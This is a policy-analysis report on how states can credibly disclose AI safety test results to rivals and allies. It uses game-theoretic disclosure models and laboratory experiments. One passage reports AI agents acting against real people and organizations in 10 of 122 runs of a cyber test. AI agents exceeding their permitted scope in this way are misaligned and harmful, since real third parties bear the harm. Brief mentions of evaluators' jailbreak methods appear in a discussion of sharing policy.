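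A program that shows its code to another may also give away its secrets. One suggestion is to put copies of both programs in a secure box, where they could examine each other and report only their decisions. The box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out anything forbidden. Two countries would have to trust the box. They would also have to design compatible systems, and DiGiovanni and Clifton recognize that this may not happen if the countries develop AI separately.

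Governments have no equivalent way to bind themselves. B can promise not to use what it learns about A's weak points, but A can't inspect the decisions B's future leaders will make, and B can't forget the information if relations get worse. The two states could exchange results in small pieces, each releasing more only after receiving something comparable. That limits what either can lose at each step, but it works only if no single piece is so valuable that the other side would take it and end the exchange.

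## Reports that cannot be checked, and the chance of later exposure

If A can't safely show B its evidence, it can still tell B the result and hope that B believes it. The unraveling argument doesn't apply to such a statement, because a state with a bad result can say the same thing as a state with a good one.

### When words carry information

Suppose every state wants B to rate it as highly as possible, whatever the truth. If one statement earned a better rating than another, every state would make the better-rated one. All the statements that states actually make must therefore earn the same rating, which is the average of 0.5, and B learns nothing from a statement such as "Our model is safe."

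B can learn more from A's words if A doesn't want B to be badly wrong. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that in this case A in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

For example, suppose A and B share an air traffic control system, and B decides what fraction of the work, from 0 to 1, to give A's AI model. B wants this fraction to equal the model's safety level. A wants it to be 0.05 higher, because its companies would profit, but no higher than that, because an accident would hurt A too. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the fraction B chooses and the fraction that side wants.

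Exact numbers can't work here. If B believed them, A would add 0.05 to each one, and B would learn to subtract it. But three vague statements can work:

| A's statement | Safety levels it covers | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If state A is at 0.40, it would like B to choose 0.45. B will choose 0.30 if A tells the truth and 0.73 if A exaggerates. A tells the truth because 0.30 is closer to 0.45. Vague reports keep A honest because they rule out small exaggerations.

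If A's bias is b, the largest number of distinct statements is the smallest whole number that is at least

−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)

A bias of 0.05 gives 2.7, which rounds up to a maximum of three. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so B learns nothing. There is also always an equilibrium in which B ignores A.

In this example, the three words still remove about 80 per cent of B's uncertainty, measured by its average squared error. They are more precise about bad results than good ones, since "high" covers more than half the scale. Rivals competing for military advantage probably have a bias well above 0.25 on most questions, though their interests may be closer on a few, such as whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

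### How likely exposure has to be

A lie is less attractive if B may discover it later. Suppose a false clean report gains A an amount G if B believes it and never finds out, and costs A an amount L if the truth comes out. An honest bad report is worth 0. If the exposure probability is e, lying pays only when

(1 − e)G > eL, or e < G/(G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 4, A should lie only if the probability of exposure is below 0.2. If A keeps the gain even after exposure, perhaps because B has already slowed its own program, the limit rises to G/L, or 0.25.

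The gain also depends on how much B trusts clean reports. Suppose half of all states have bad results, and the value of a clean report to A equals the probability B assigns to its being true. With L still at 4, every state with bad results lies if the exposure probability is below about 11 per cent. Between 11 and 20 per cent, only some do. At 15 per cent, about 42 per cent of states with bad results lie, and a clean report has a 71 per cent chance of being true. Imperfect detection can therefore make reports fairly informative.

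A small annual risk of exposure also adds up. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of exposure within five years is 23 per cent. But this deters A only if later exposure would still hurt it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race and shows that a large prize can outweigh the risk of being found out. Developers who ignore safety move faster through a series of rounds, but they risk a disaster and earn nothing for any round in which they are found out. In a race of 100 rounds with a very large final prize, unsafe developers came to dominate a simulated population at a 60 per cent risk of disaster, even though half of their unsafe rounds were discovered. In a race of a million rounds, where developers earned most of their rewards along the way, a high enough chance of discovery kept unsafe behavior rare.

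### Exaggeration that everyone expects

Penalties for lying don't necessarily make reports accurate. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies senders who lose more from bigger lies, either because a later audit may catch them or because falsifying data takes work. In equilibrium, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it.

Suppose A wants B's rating to be 0.3 above the truth, a gap large enough that cheap talk would be useless, and that A's penalty for exaggerating is 0.3 times the square of the exaggeration. In the solution to Kartik's equations for these numbers, a state whose true level is 0.11 claims 0.5, and B correctly reads the claim as 0.11. All states above about 0.24 claim the maximum of 1, and B rates them at 0.62. A state at 0.5 that reported its level honestly would be rated 0.11, so it has to exaggerate too.

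B isn't fooled on average, but it can't distinguish among the safest three-quarters of states. If the cost of lying is higher, fewer states make the top claim and reports are closer to the truth. In this example, B learns something as long as the multiplier on the cost of lying, currently 0.3, stays above 0.05.

Kartik also lets the sender say nothing. The same pattern can still hold if B assumes the worst about a sender that stays silent. If every sender wants the highest possible rating, this model connects the two kinds of report in disclosure theory. When senders lose almost nothing by lying, they all claim to be perfect and the receiver learns nothing, as with cheap talk. When they would lose an enormous amount, almost all of them tell the truth, as with verifiable disclosure.

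### A reputation for honesty

No court fines a government for lying to a rival, so much of L has to come from later dealings. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori, 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other repeatedly. Others are less likely to believe a state they have caught bluffing, which makes it less likely to achieve its goals in the near future. A state may therefore tell the truth now so that others will believe it later. If a false safety report were worth as much to A as one year of being believed, and exposure took away four such years, the limit would again be 0.2.

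This suggests that A might admit a bad result on a minor danger so that B will believe its reassurance about a serious one. It also suggests that concern for its reputation will do little to keep A honest if A expects AI to give it a lasting advantage, since it would then have little need for B's trust.

Political scientists disagree about how much reputation matters. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation isn't worth fighting for. His conclusion makes it risky to assume that governments judge each other consistently by past behavior, though it concerns fighting and doesn't show that lying has no consequences. There is also some evidence that reputations carry over mainly between connected disputes. If so, a false AI report might damage A's credibility in later AI talks without much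 affecting whether B believes A about trade.

### Why leaks can encourage silence

Suppose again that A can prove its result, so it can hide a bad one but can't lie about it. The risk that a hidden result will leak can lead A to publish either more or less.

In the earlier example, B thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that A has tested, and without leaks, states that have tested stay silent if their results are below 1/3. Suppose half of all hidden results reach B before it acts, and A faces no penalty when this happens. If A's result leaks, B gives A the same rating as if A had published it, so A needs to consider only what happens if the result doesn't leak.

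In that case, its silence looks more innocent than before. Leaks have removed half of the states that were hiding something, but none of the untested ones, which had nothing to leak. If t is the new threshold, B's rating of the remaining silent states is

s = [0.25 × 0.5 + 0.375t × (t/2)] / (0.25 + 0.375t)

Without a penalty, s must equal t, which gives a threshold of about 0.39. States between 0.33 and 0.39 used to publish and now stay silent.

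A penalty can reverse this. Suppose A loses 0.1 whenever a result it was hiding comes out. At the threshold, silence gives A an even chance of s or t − 0.1, and this must be as good as publishing:

0.5s + 0.5(t − 0.1) = t, so s = t + 0.1

The threshold then falls to about 0.29. A penalty of about 0.056 would cancel the effect of the leaks and return the threshold to 1/3.

These calculations use the model in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020), which adds an outside source, such as a financial analyst, to the uncertain-testing model. The paper proves that more outside information always leaves the market better informed overall, even when companies respond by publishing less. In the example without a penalty, leaks reduce B's average squared error by about 16 per cent. The paper also cites studies in which companies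 issued more earnings guidance after they lost analysts for unrelated reasons, such as mergers between brokerages. The model predicts this response if analysts mostly uncover what managers already know.

### What comes out, and what it proves

An AI test result could come to light in several ways. A spy or an unhappy employee could copy a test file. B could test a model that A has released, or an accident could reveal a fault. Someone might also mention a secret test without giving the result. These kinds of exposure have different effects because only some of them show that A knew the result.

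| What B discovers half the time | Possible source | Threshold | Tested states whose result B never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.33 | 33% |
| A hidden result, with no penalty for A | Stolen test file | 0.39 | 19% |
| A hidden result, with a penalty of 0.1 | Stolen test file | 0.29 | 15% |
| A's safety level, whether or not A has tested | B's own tests of a released model | 0.33 | 17% |
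| Only that A is hiding a result | Intercepted message about a test | 0.26 | 26% |

B's own tests don't change the threshold if they are equally likely to succeed whether or not A has tested. They remove the same share of tested and untested states from the silent group, so a silent state is just as likely as before to be untested. The tests also reveal many results directly, but B can't test a model that A keeps secret.

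A fault found by outsiders doesn't prove that A was hiding anything, which makes punishment harder. Frenkel and colleagues show that if outsiders can sometimes discover a result the sender doesn't have, a penalty that depends on how guilty the sender looks can't produce full disclosure. This is because the fewer states hide their results, the more likely it is that a state with a newly discovered fault didn't know about it. An accident also leaves it unclear whether the state knew. But a stolen file proves that A knew, and in the example, a fixed penalty of 0.5 would then make every tested state publish. However, B might hesitate to accuse A publicly if doing so would expose B's spy, and A would then keep its reputation with everyone else.

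The last row reflects an idea from *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure* (Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, 2022). If B learns only that A is hiding a result, B assumes the result is bad and, in the example, rates A at 0.13. States with middling results publish to avoid such a low rating. B therefore has more influence over A's decision when it knows less about the result. The effect disappears if A can publish after the leak and cares only about its final rating, because A can then wait to see whether anyone finds out.

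Ebert and colleagues also find that making leaks more common can first reduce disclosure and then increase it. For example, suppose four in five leaks reveal the result and the rest reveal only that a result exists. The threshold for disclosure rises to 0.35 when half of hidden results leak, but falls to 0.25 when 90 per cent do.

B may also receive a rumor and not know whether it is true. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, consider news that may be accurate or pure noise, and is more likely to be accurate if the sender has a result. The sender always hides results below one level, always publishes those above a higher one, and sometimes publishes those in between. Even the lower level is above the single threshold that would apply without rumors, so rumors reduce disclosure. Rumors also can't do much to help a silent A. If B hears that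 A's model did extremely well but A hasn't published the result, B should conclude that the rumor is false.

### When a bigger penalty produces more silence

The form of a penalty can matter more than its size. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who, if caught hiding information, must pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. In a wide range of cases, larger damages and more frequent detection both lead the seller to hide more.

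One reason is that a seller right at the threshold isn't overpaid, so it would owe nothing if caught. The other is that buyers expect compensation if they are deceived, so they will pay more for something whose quality the seller hasn't disclosed, which makes silence more rewarding.

Suppose B catches half of the states that hide results and makes each repay the full amount by which B overrated it. With a 75 per cent chance of testing, the threshold again rises from 0.33 to 0.39. If the same payment went to a third party, the threshold would stay at 0.33. The fixed penalty in the earlier example works better because even a state at the threshold must pay it.

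However, Dye finds that proportional damages encourage sellers to invest more in quality beforehand, since a seller with a better result is less likely to have anything to hide. Such damages might therefore make A more secretive but also give it a reason to make its model safer.

Penalties can also change which results stay hidden. Ebert and colleagues describe an earlier model of shareholder lawsuits in which managers publish very good and very bad news but withhold results in the middle. If exposure brings a much heavier penalty for hiding the worst results, B shouldn't automatically assume that a silent state has one of them.

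### Costly signals instead of words

A can try to back up its words by doing something a dishonest state would be unwilling to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. It regards private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, useful mainly alongside stronger measures, and compares four kinds of costly signal.

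| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Voters may not mind, and foreign governments may be too weak to punish it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
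| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow | The deposit might have to be enormous |

Sunk costs often signal determination, but they are poor signals of restraint. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 5 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gains the same 5, plus another 20 from dominating its rivals later, so it will accept any upfront cost that the restrained state would. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint could distinguish the two states, because the restrained state never expects to incur it, but the penalty would have to exceed 20.

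Patell and Guest point out that penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Its leaders or their aims may also change, so a sincere promise by one government doesn't guarantee what the next will do. A state could instead try to make aggression impossible by building AI systems that lack certain abilities or refuse certain requests. But rivals would have to verify this for every known system and be confident that no secret ones existed, which is the same problem that made A rely on words.

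Still, a signal doesn't have to remove all doubt. Patell and Guest note that rivals may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, or whether the United States would use that advantage against them. A modest increase in confidence might be enough to stop them from attacking.

Costly signals may work better for claims about safety than for promises of restraint, because an unsafe model can make the signal more expensive. Suppose A deposits 10 units with a neutral country and loses them if its model causes a serious accident abroad. If the chance of such an accident is 2 per cent for a safe model and 30 per cent for an unsafe one, the expected losses are 0.2 and 3 units respectively. If a good rating is worth 1 unit, only a state that believes its model is safe will make the deposit. The two sides would need to agree on who decides what caused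 an accident, which would probably be easier for a commercial product than for a secret military system.

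## One report, several audiences

So far, A's reports have had only one reader, its rival B. In practice, a safety report would also reach A's allies, its voters and the companies whose models it describes, and they may react very differently.

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gave all of these readers bad news about the institute's own work. It covered the July cyber test, in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. An allied government might conclude that Britain admits its mistakes and trust its next reassurance more. Voters might be alarmed, and a company could lose customers if people linked its model to the incident. A rival could use the report as a talking point or look for similar gaps in AISI's security. AISI later described the repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*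 (2026), and it would have been hard to do so without admitting the fault.

Readers can also react differently to good news. If A shows that its model is very reliable, an ally may be reassured, while B may conclude that A's army can start using the model sooner.

### Speaking to a rival and an ally at once

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) ask when a second listener makes an uncheckable statement more credible. In their model, the sender knows which of two possibilities is true, and each of two receivers chooses between two actions. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each receiver.

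Suppose A's model is either safe or unsafe. B will slow its own AI program if it believes the model is safe, and an ally, C, will lend A engineers if it believes the model is unsafe. A wants both, whether or not the model is safe. B's restraint is always worth 2 to A. The engineers are worth 3 if the model is unsafe, because A then has a serious fault to repair, and 1 if it is safe. The table gives A's payoff from each statement if B and C believe it.

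| A's model | "Safe", told only to B | "Unsafe", told only to C | "Safe", told to both | "Unsafe", told to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In private, A would always tell B "safe" and C "unsafe", so neither should believe it. In public, A has to tell both the same thing. It does better with "safe" if the model is safe (2 against 1) and with "unsafe" if it isn't (3 against 2), so both can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a company that is tempted to overstate its profits to bond raters to get a high credit rating, and to understate them to its union to keep wage demands low.

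A public statement can also be credible when A would be honest in private with only one of its audiences. Suppose that C plans to use A's model in its own hospitals, and that A would lose 3 if C mistook a safe model for an unsafe one or the reverse. A would then tell C the truth in private. In public, if the model is unsafe, A could gain 2 by deceiving B but would lose 3 by misleading C. A therefore tells the truth, and B can believe the statement because C hears it too.

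If B's restraint were worth 5, however, A would lie in public, and both B and C would have to ignore the statement. A could then inform C only in private, and could not credibly inform B through any channel. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and suggest it could affect treaty talks. If every negotiating statement were public, leaders might try to please their voters and say nothing of substance to each other.

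They prove that a sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest with both in public. The reverse isn't true, as the table shows.

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students. In the two games that made up the mutual-discipline case, senders told the truth 43 and 63 per cent of the time when they addressed one receiver, and 94 per cent when they addressed both. In the case where one honest relationship should have been enough, senders told the truth in public 92 per cent of the time, but receivers whose interests conflicted with theirs acted on the message only 17 per cent of the time. These receivers seem to have considered only their own relationship with the sender. B might likewise dismiss a public statement without asking what A would lose by misleading C. The students' mistakes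 tended to disappear with experience, but governments get far less practice.

Even when both readers would believe an honest public statement, A may prefer to say nothing. Suppose B and C both start out thinking there is a 60 per cent chance that the model is safe. B will slow down if it puts that chance at 40 per cent or more, and C will send engineers if it puts it at 80 per cent or less. By staying silent, A gets both benefits, worth 3 if the model is safe and 5 if it isn't. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom may stay with the firm as long as he names neither. They would expect such a sender to avoid speaking in public but still be willing to talk in private, where its words mean nothing.

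### When both readers can check the evidence

*Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline disappears if the sender can prove what it says. In the example above, B and C would no longer need it. A would prove to B in private that its model was safe whenever that was true, so B could take silence as a sign that the model was unsafe. Similarly, if A gave C no proof that the model was unsafe, C could infer that it was safe.

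But checkable evidence also allows a new problem, which the paper calls mutual subversion, where A would reveal everything to each reader in private but not to both in public. Suppose the engineers are worth 3 to a state with a safe model, because they would help it put the model to use, but only 1 to a state with an unsafe one. In public, a safe state would now rather pass for unsafe, and an unsafe state would rather pass for safe. This kind of loop leaves readers with no worst case to assume. If B and C have the same standards as before, at least one type of state does better by keeping quiet, whatever they infer from silence.

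In these cases the sender always does better communicating in public. A government that insists on reporting only in public may therefore have chosen the setting in which it has to reveal the least, and B and C would learn more by asking for separate confidential reports.

### When A can't predict the reaction

A state may also be unsure what a reader wants. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, study senders who face this uncertainty and dislike risk. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they give the example of a politician who is known to have paid little tax and is deciding whether to publish his old tax returns. Voters might admire a high income, or prefer a low one that would excuse how little he paid.

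For AI, suppose that A can prove its safety level x, and that all levels from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Moderates and hawks in B's government are equally likely to decide how to respond. Moderates will give A a rating of x, while hawks will give it 1 − x because they see a reliable model as a military threat. Every published result therefore gets an average rating of 0.5, but the rating for a very good or very bad result depends heavily on which group decides.

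Both groups dislike uncertainty, so they take 0.1 off a silent state's rating. A values a rating at its square root, so a rise from 0 to 0.25 matters as much to it as a rise from 0.25 to 1.

| A's safety level | Rating if A publishes | Average value of publishing | Value of silence (a rating of 0.4) | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 or 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.63 | Stay silent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Publish |
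| 0.96 | 0.96 or 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.63 | Stay silent |

In equilibrium, states below 0.1 and above 0.9 stay silent and the rest publish. The silent states average 0.5, so B discounts them only because it dislikes uncertainty.

The unraveling argument fails here because A doesn't know which results its reader will reward. B can't treat silence as bad news when the safest states have as much reason to keep quiet as the most dangerous ones. B could still force every state to publish by assuming that all silent states were at one extreme, but it would have no good reason to choose one extreme over the other.

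This result depends on A's dislike of risk. If A cared only about its average rating, publishing would be worth 0.5 at every level and silence 0.4, so every state would publish. Bond and Zeng find that senders disclose less when they are more risk-averse, and more when their receivers are more risk-averse.

Bond and Zeng cite a study of business schools in which the top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. This fits the model, although a famous school may not need to advertise. They also conclude that companies disclose less when regulators require any disclosure to be entirely public. A treaty that made states publish whatever they reported might similarly deter a cautious government that would have reported to a few chosen readers.

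### Confidential channels and missing witnesses

A confidential report lets A show details to one government without giving them to everyone else. It also spares A's companies and officials a public row over a bad result. The system that the US and China have proposed for notifying each other of AI incidents could work this way.

However, it's easier to lie when fewer people can see the lie. Suppose ten people in A's companies and agencies know the true result, and each has a 3 per cent chance of exposing a false claim if they see it. If A makes the claim in public, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them will expose it. If only two of them see a confidential report, the chance is 6 per cent. In the earlier example, A gained from lying only when the exposure probability was below 20 per cent, so A would lie in private but not in public. The difference would be smaller in a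 country where people are too frightened to contradict the government.

A private channel is therefore better suited to test logs that B can check than to bare assurances. A could also publish a short summary and give B the details in confidence. People at home could then contradict a false summary, but they couldn't check whether it matched the confidential details.

A also can't safely tell B and C different things if they might compare what they were told. A rival and an ally may be unlikely to do this, but two allies could do it easily. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a reader should infer when a sender says something in private that it could have said in public. B might reasonably wonder whether A spoke privately to protect a secret or to avoid people who would know the claim was false.

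### What allied testing institutes share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should tell their counterparts in friendly countries. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group they belong to became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain coordinates the network, which has nine other members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US) and does not include China.

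Thurnherr sorts information by how much it would help the network, whether it belongs to a company, and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems.

| Thurnherr's category | What it covers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
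| "Gray Area" | Results shared after a model's release, early research, forecasts, detailed test methods | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a particular ally |

Thurnherr would share no test results by default, so an ally that receives none has little reason to suspect bad ones. A result also moves from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" once the company releases the model, so an ally may only need to wait until then.

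Much of Thurnherr's caution concerns a different audience, the companies. If an institute passes on too much, companies that aren't legally obliged to cooperate may stop giving it information, and the institute may not know what to ask for. If A is more open with C today, it could therefore have fewer results to report next year.

The network has made the most visible progress on material that Thurnherr considers easy to share. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance on good testing practice, completed in July 2026. The network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Joint tests reduce the need to trust an ally's report, because the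 allies help to produce the results.

Access to unreleased models is more fragile, even between close allies. AISI lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026 after the White House asked both companies to wait for an American review. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official quoted by Kelly said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Britain could infer very little about a particular model from the delay. The administration had dropped the request by mid-October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported.

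Canada's AI safety institute proposes writing different versions for different readers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends openness by default but distinguishes between the public, developers, and trusted bodies such as allied governments. Developers may need to know exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards. The institute would also allow evaluators to send such methods securely to members of the network, which goes further than Thurnherr's case-by-case approach. The public version would leave out these methods and dangerous test questions. It would also leave out a large share of the other questions, so that developers can't train models on them.

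As a rival, B would get only the public version. It shouldn't read much into the missing jailbreak instructions, since a careful evaluator would remove them whatever the result. But the Canadian institute wants even public reports to include the purpose of the test, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the scores and any conflicts of interest. A could publish most of these details without helping an attacker, so B would have better reason to be suspicious if they were missing.

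## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and silence

The theory depends heavily on B drawing the right conclusion when A says nothing. Economists have tested this by paying people to play simple disclosure games. Senders publish most of their good results, but they hide more of their bad ones than the unraveling argument predicts, partly because receivers judge silent senders too favorably.

### The secret-number game

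In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the basic unraveling argument on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip reporting, but couldn't lie. The other participant, the receiver, then guessed the number to the nearest half. Both knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen to skip.

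If the secret number was b and the guess was a, the payoffs in the experiment's own currency were

Receiver: 110 − 20|b − a|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 20(5 − a)^1.4

The sender's payoff depended on the receiver's guess, regardless of the secret number. The sender earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5 and about 57 if the receiver guessed 3, but lost about 29 if the receiver guessed 1. Participants saw these payoffs in a table and received $26.60 on average.

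Under the unraveling argument, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should guess 1 after silence. Jin and colleagues compared three groups. In one, participants kept the same role throughout. In the other two, roles changed at random, and one of these groups also got feedback after every round, learning the secret number even if the sender had hidden it.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
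|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
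| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when senders stayed silent. On the scale from 0 to 1, receivers with fixed roles guessed 0.31 after silence, while the hidden results averaged 0.18. Senders with a 2 therefore did better by hiding it, and more than half of them did.

When Jin and colleagues asked senders at the end what receivers had guessed after silence, those with fixed roles put the average at 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers with fixed roles were less accurate about senders. They thought that only 27 per cent of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42 per cent had, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. If B similarly overestimates how often states with middling results keep quiet, it will infer a better result from A's silence than it should.

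Most receivers seem to have either fully accounted for the senders' motives or ignored them. How a government interprets silence might similarly depend on which analyst writes the assessment.

### What corrected the mistake

With feedback, receivers were guessing almost exactly right by the last 15 rounds, and senders had adapted. In the last five rounds, two-thirds of senders with a 2 and all senders with a 3 reported their number. On average, each participant in this group encountered a silent sender only seven or eight times in the whole experiment. People can apparently learn from a small number of cases if they find out the truth immediately after each one.

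Participants who changed roles still guessed too high when someone else stayed silent, even though they had hidden bad numbers themselves. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed these participants how often senders had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number, but this did not help either. In the group without feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw this information and 2.17 in the five rounds after, while the hidden numbers averaged about 1.6.

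Higher pay made little difference either. When the 57 receivers with fixed roles made one more guess after silence, at ten times the usual payoff, their errors were about as large as before.

The result also held when Jin and colleagues changed the numbers and the participants. With secret numbers from 1 to 10, 84 people guessed 3.42 on average after silence, when the true average was 2.62. In sessions at New York University, 212 people guessed 2.08 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.63.

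Receivers are not the only cause of incomplete disclosure. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which a computer played the receiver, so the receiver couldn't be naive. Some senders still hid information they should have disclosed. Even if B were perfectly consistent, it might not get every result that A would gain by publishing.

### Several results at once

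A real safety report would cover many tests, and reporting a good result while omitting another might make B more suspicious than reporting nothing. Farina and Leccese tested this idea on 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a game much like the one at Harvard, with one secret number. For the other half, the sender had two independent numbers and could report both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number separately. Everyone played 50 rounds in a fixed role without feedback.

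Senders with two numbers were more open about bad ones, reporting 33 per cent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17 per cent in the one-number game. But they reported both numbers in only 47 per cent of rounds, while senders with one number reported it in 57 per cent. In 37 per cent of rounds, senders with two numbers reported only one, usually the higher.

Receivers were not suspicious enough of partial reports. When a sender reported only one of the two numbers, the hidden number averaged 1.83, but receivers guessed about 2.60. They were no more suspicious of a partial report than of complete silence. In both cases they were less suspicious than receivers in the one-number game, who guessed 2.25. Many thought there was a substantial chance that the hidden number was higher than the reported one. They seem to have treated the sender's decisions about the two numbers as unrelated.

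The extra openness arose because senders underestimated how trusting receivers were. Farina and Leccese paid participants for accurate predictions and found that senders expected an average guess of 1.75 after a partial report. With accurate expectations, senders could have earned more by hiding more.

If governments behave in the same way, A's first reports on a fixed list of tests may be fairly frank, because A will expect B to notice any gaps. A could become less frank if it discovers that B doesn't react to gaps. B would also read partial reports too generously. In the earlier example, where A publishes ten passes out of twelve standard tests, B might assume that A had simply not got round to the other two.

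Two features of the experiment limit this comparison. A receiver could see that exactly one number was missing, while B may not know how many tests A ran. The two numbers were also independent, so a high one was no evidence about the other. Real test results may be related, and if they are, a good published result is a reason to expect a missing one to be somewhat better.

### Two senders competing for one receiver

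Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran an experiment with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. In the basic version, one sender faced one receiver. In the competitive version, the receiver saw two senders' decisions side by side, guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then paid only one sender, choosing the preferred one 75 per cent of the time. Participants played 30 rounds without feedback.

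The table sets Sheth's disclosure rates beside those from Maryland.

| Secret number | Maryland, one number | Maryland, two numbers | Nottingham, one sender | Nottingham, two senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 92% | 91% | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% | 97% | 98% |

Competition led senders to report more of their 2s, 3s and 4s, and the average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62. Receivers' guesses about hidden numbers didn't change significantly, so comparing the two senders didn't make receivers more skeptical. Receivers still earned more, because they had to guess less often.

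This is encouraging for B because it shows that a receiver can get more disclosure just by favoring senders who disclose, even if it gets no better at interpreting silence. A country choosing between American and Chinese AI models for its hospitals could prefer the supplier that publishes its test results. B is less able to do this with a rival, because it usually can't replace one hostile state with another.

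### When the sender may have nothing to report

In the games described so far, receivers knew that the sender had a number to report. In two older experiments, by King and Wallin in 1991 and Dickhaut and colleagues in 2003, investors bid for an asset whose seller might or might not know its quality. Farina and Leccese describe the results as broadly in line with the theory. This suggests that people can make some allowance for a sender who has nothing to report. However, the investors were bidding against each other, and Jin and colleagues warn that auctions can introduce their own biases.

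In Jansen and Pollak's *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (2014), participants played competing firms. A firm might learn whether demand for its product was high or low. It could then prove what it had learned, but a firm that had learned nothing couldn't prove that. Jansen and Pollak ran seven versions of the game, five in which firms chose how much to produce and two in which they chose prices.

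Participants whose firms chose quantities disclosed low demand significantly more often than high demand, because a competitor that expects high demand will produce more. Those whose firms chose prices disclosed high demand more often, because a competitor that expects high demand will charge more. Their subsequent production and pricing decisions were also largely consistent with the theory.

People can evidently work out which news to hide from a competitor, even when the news is good, so B's analysts would be wrong to assume that whatever A hides is bad.

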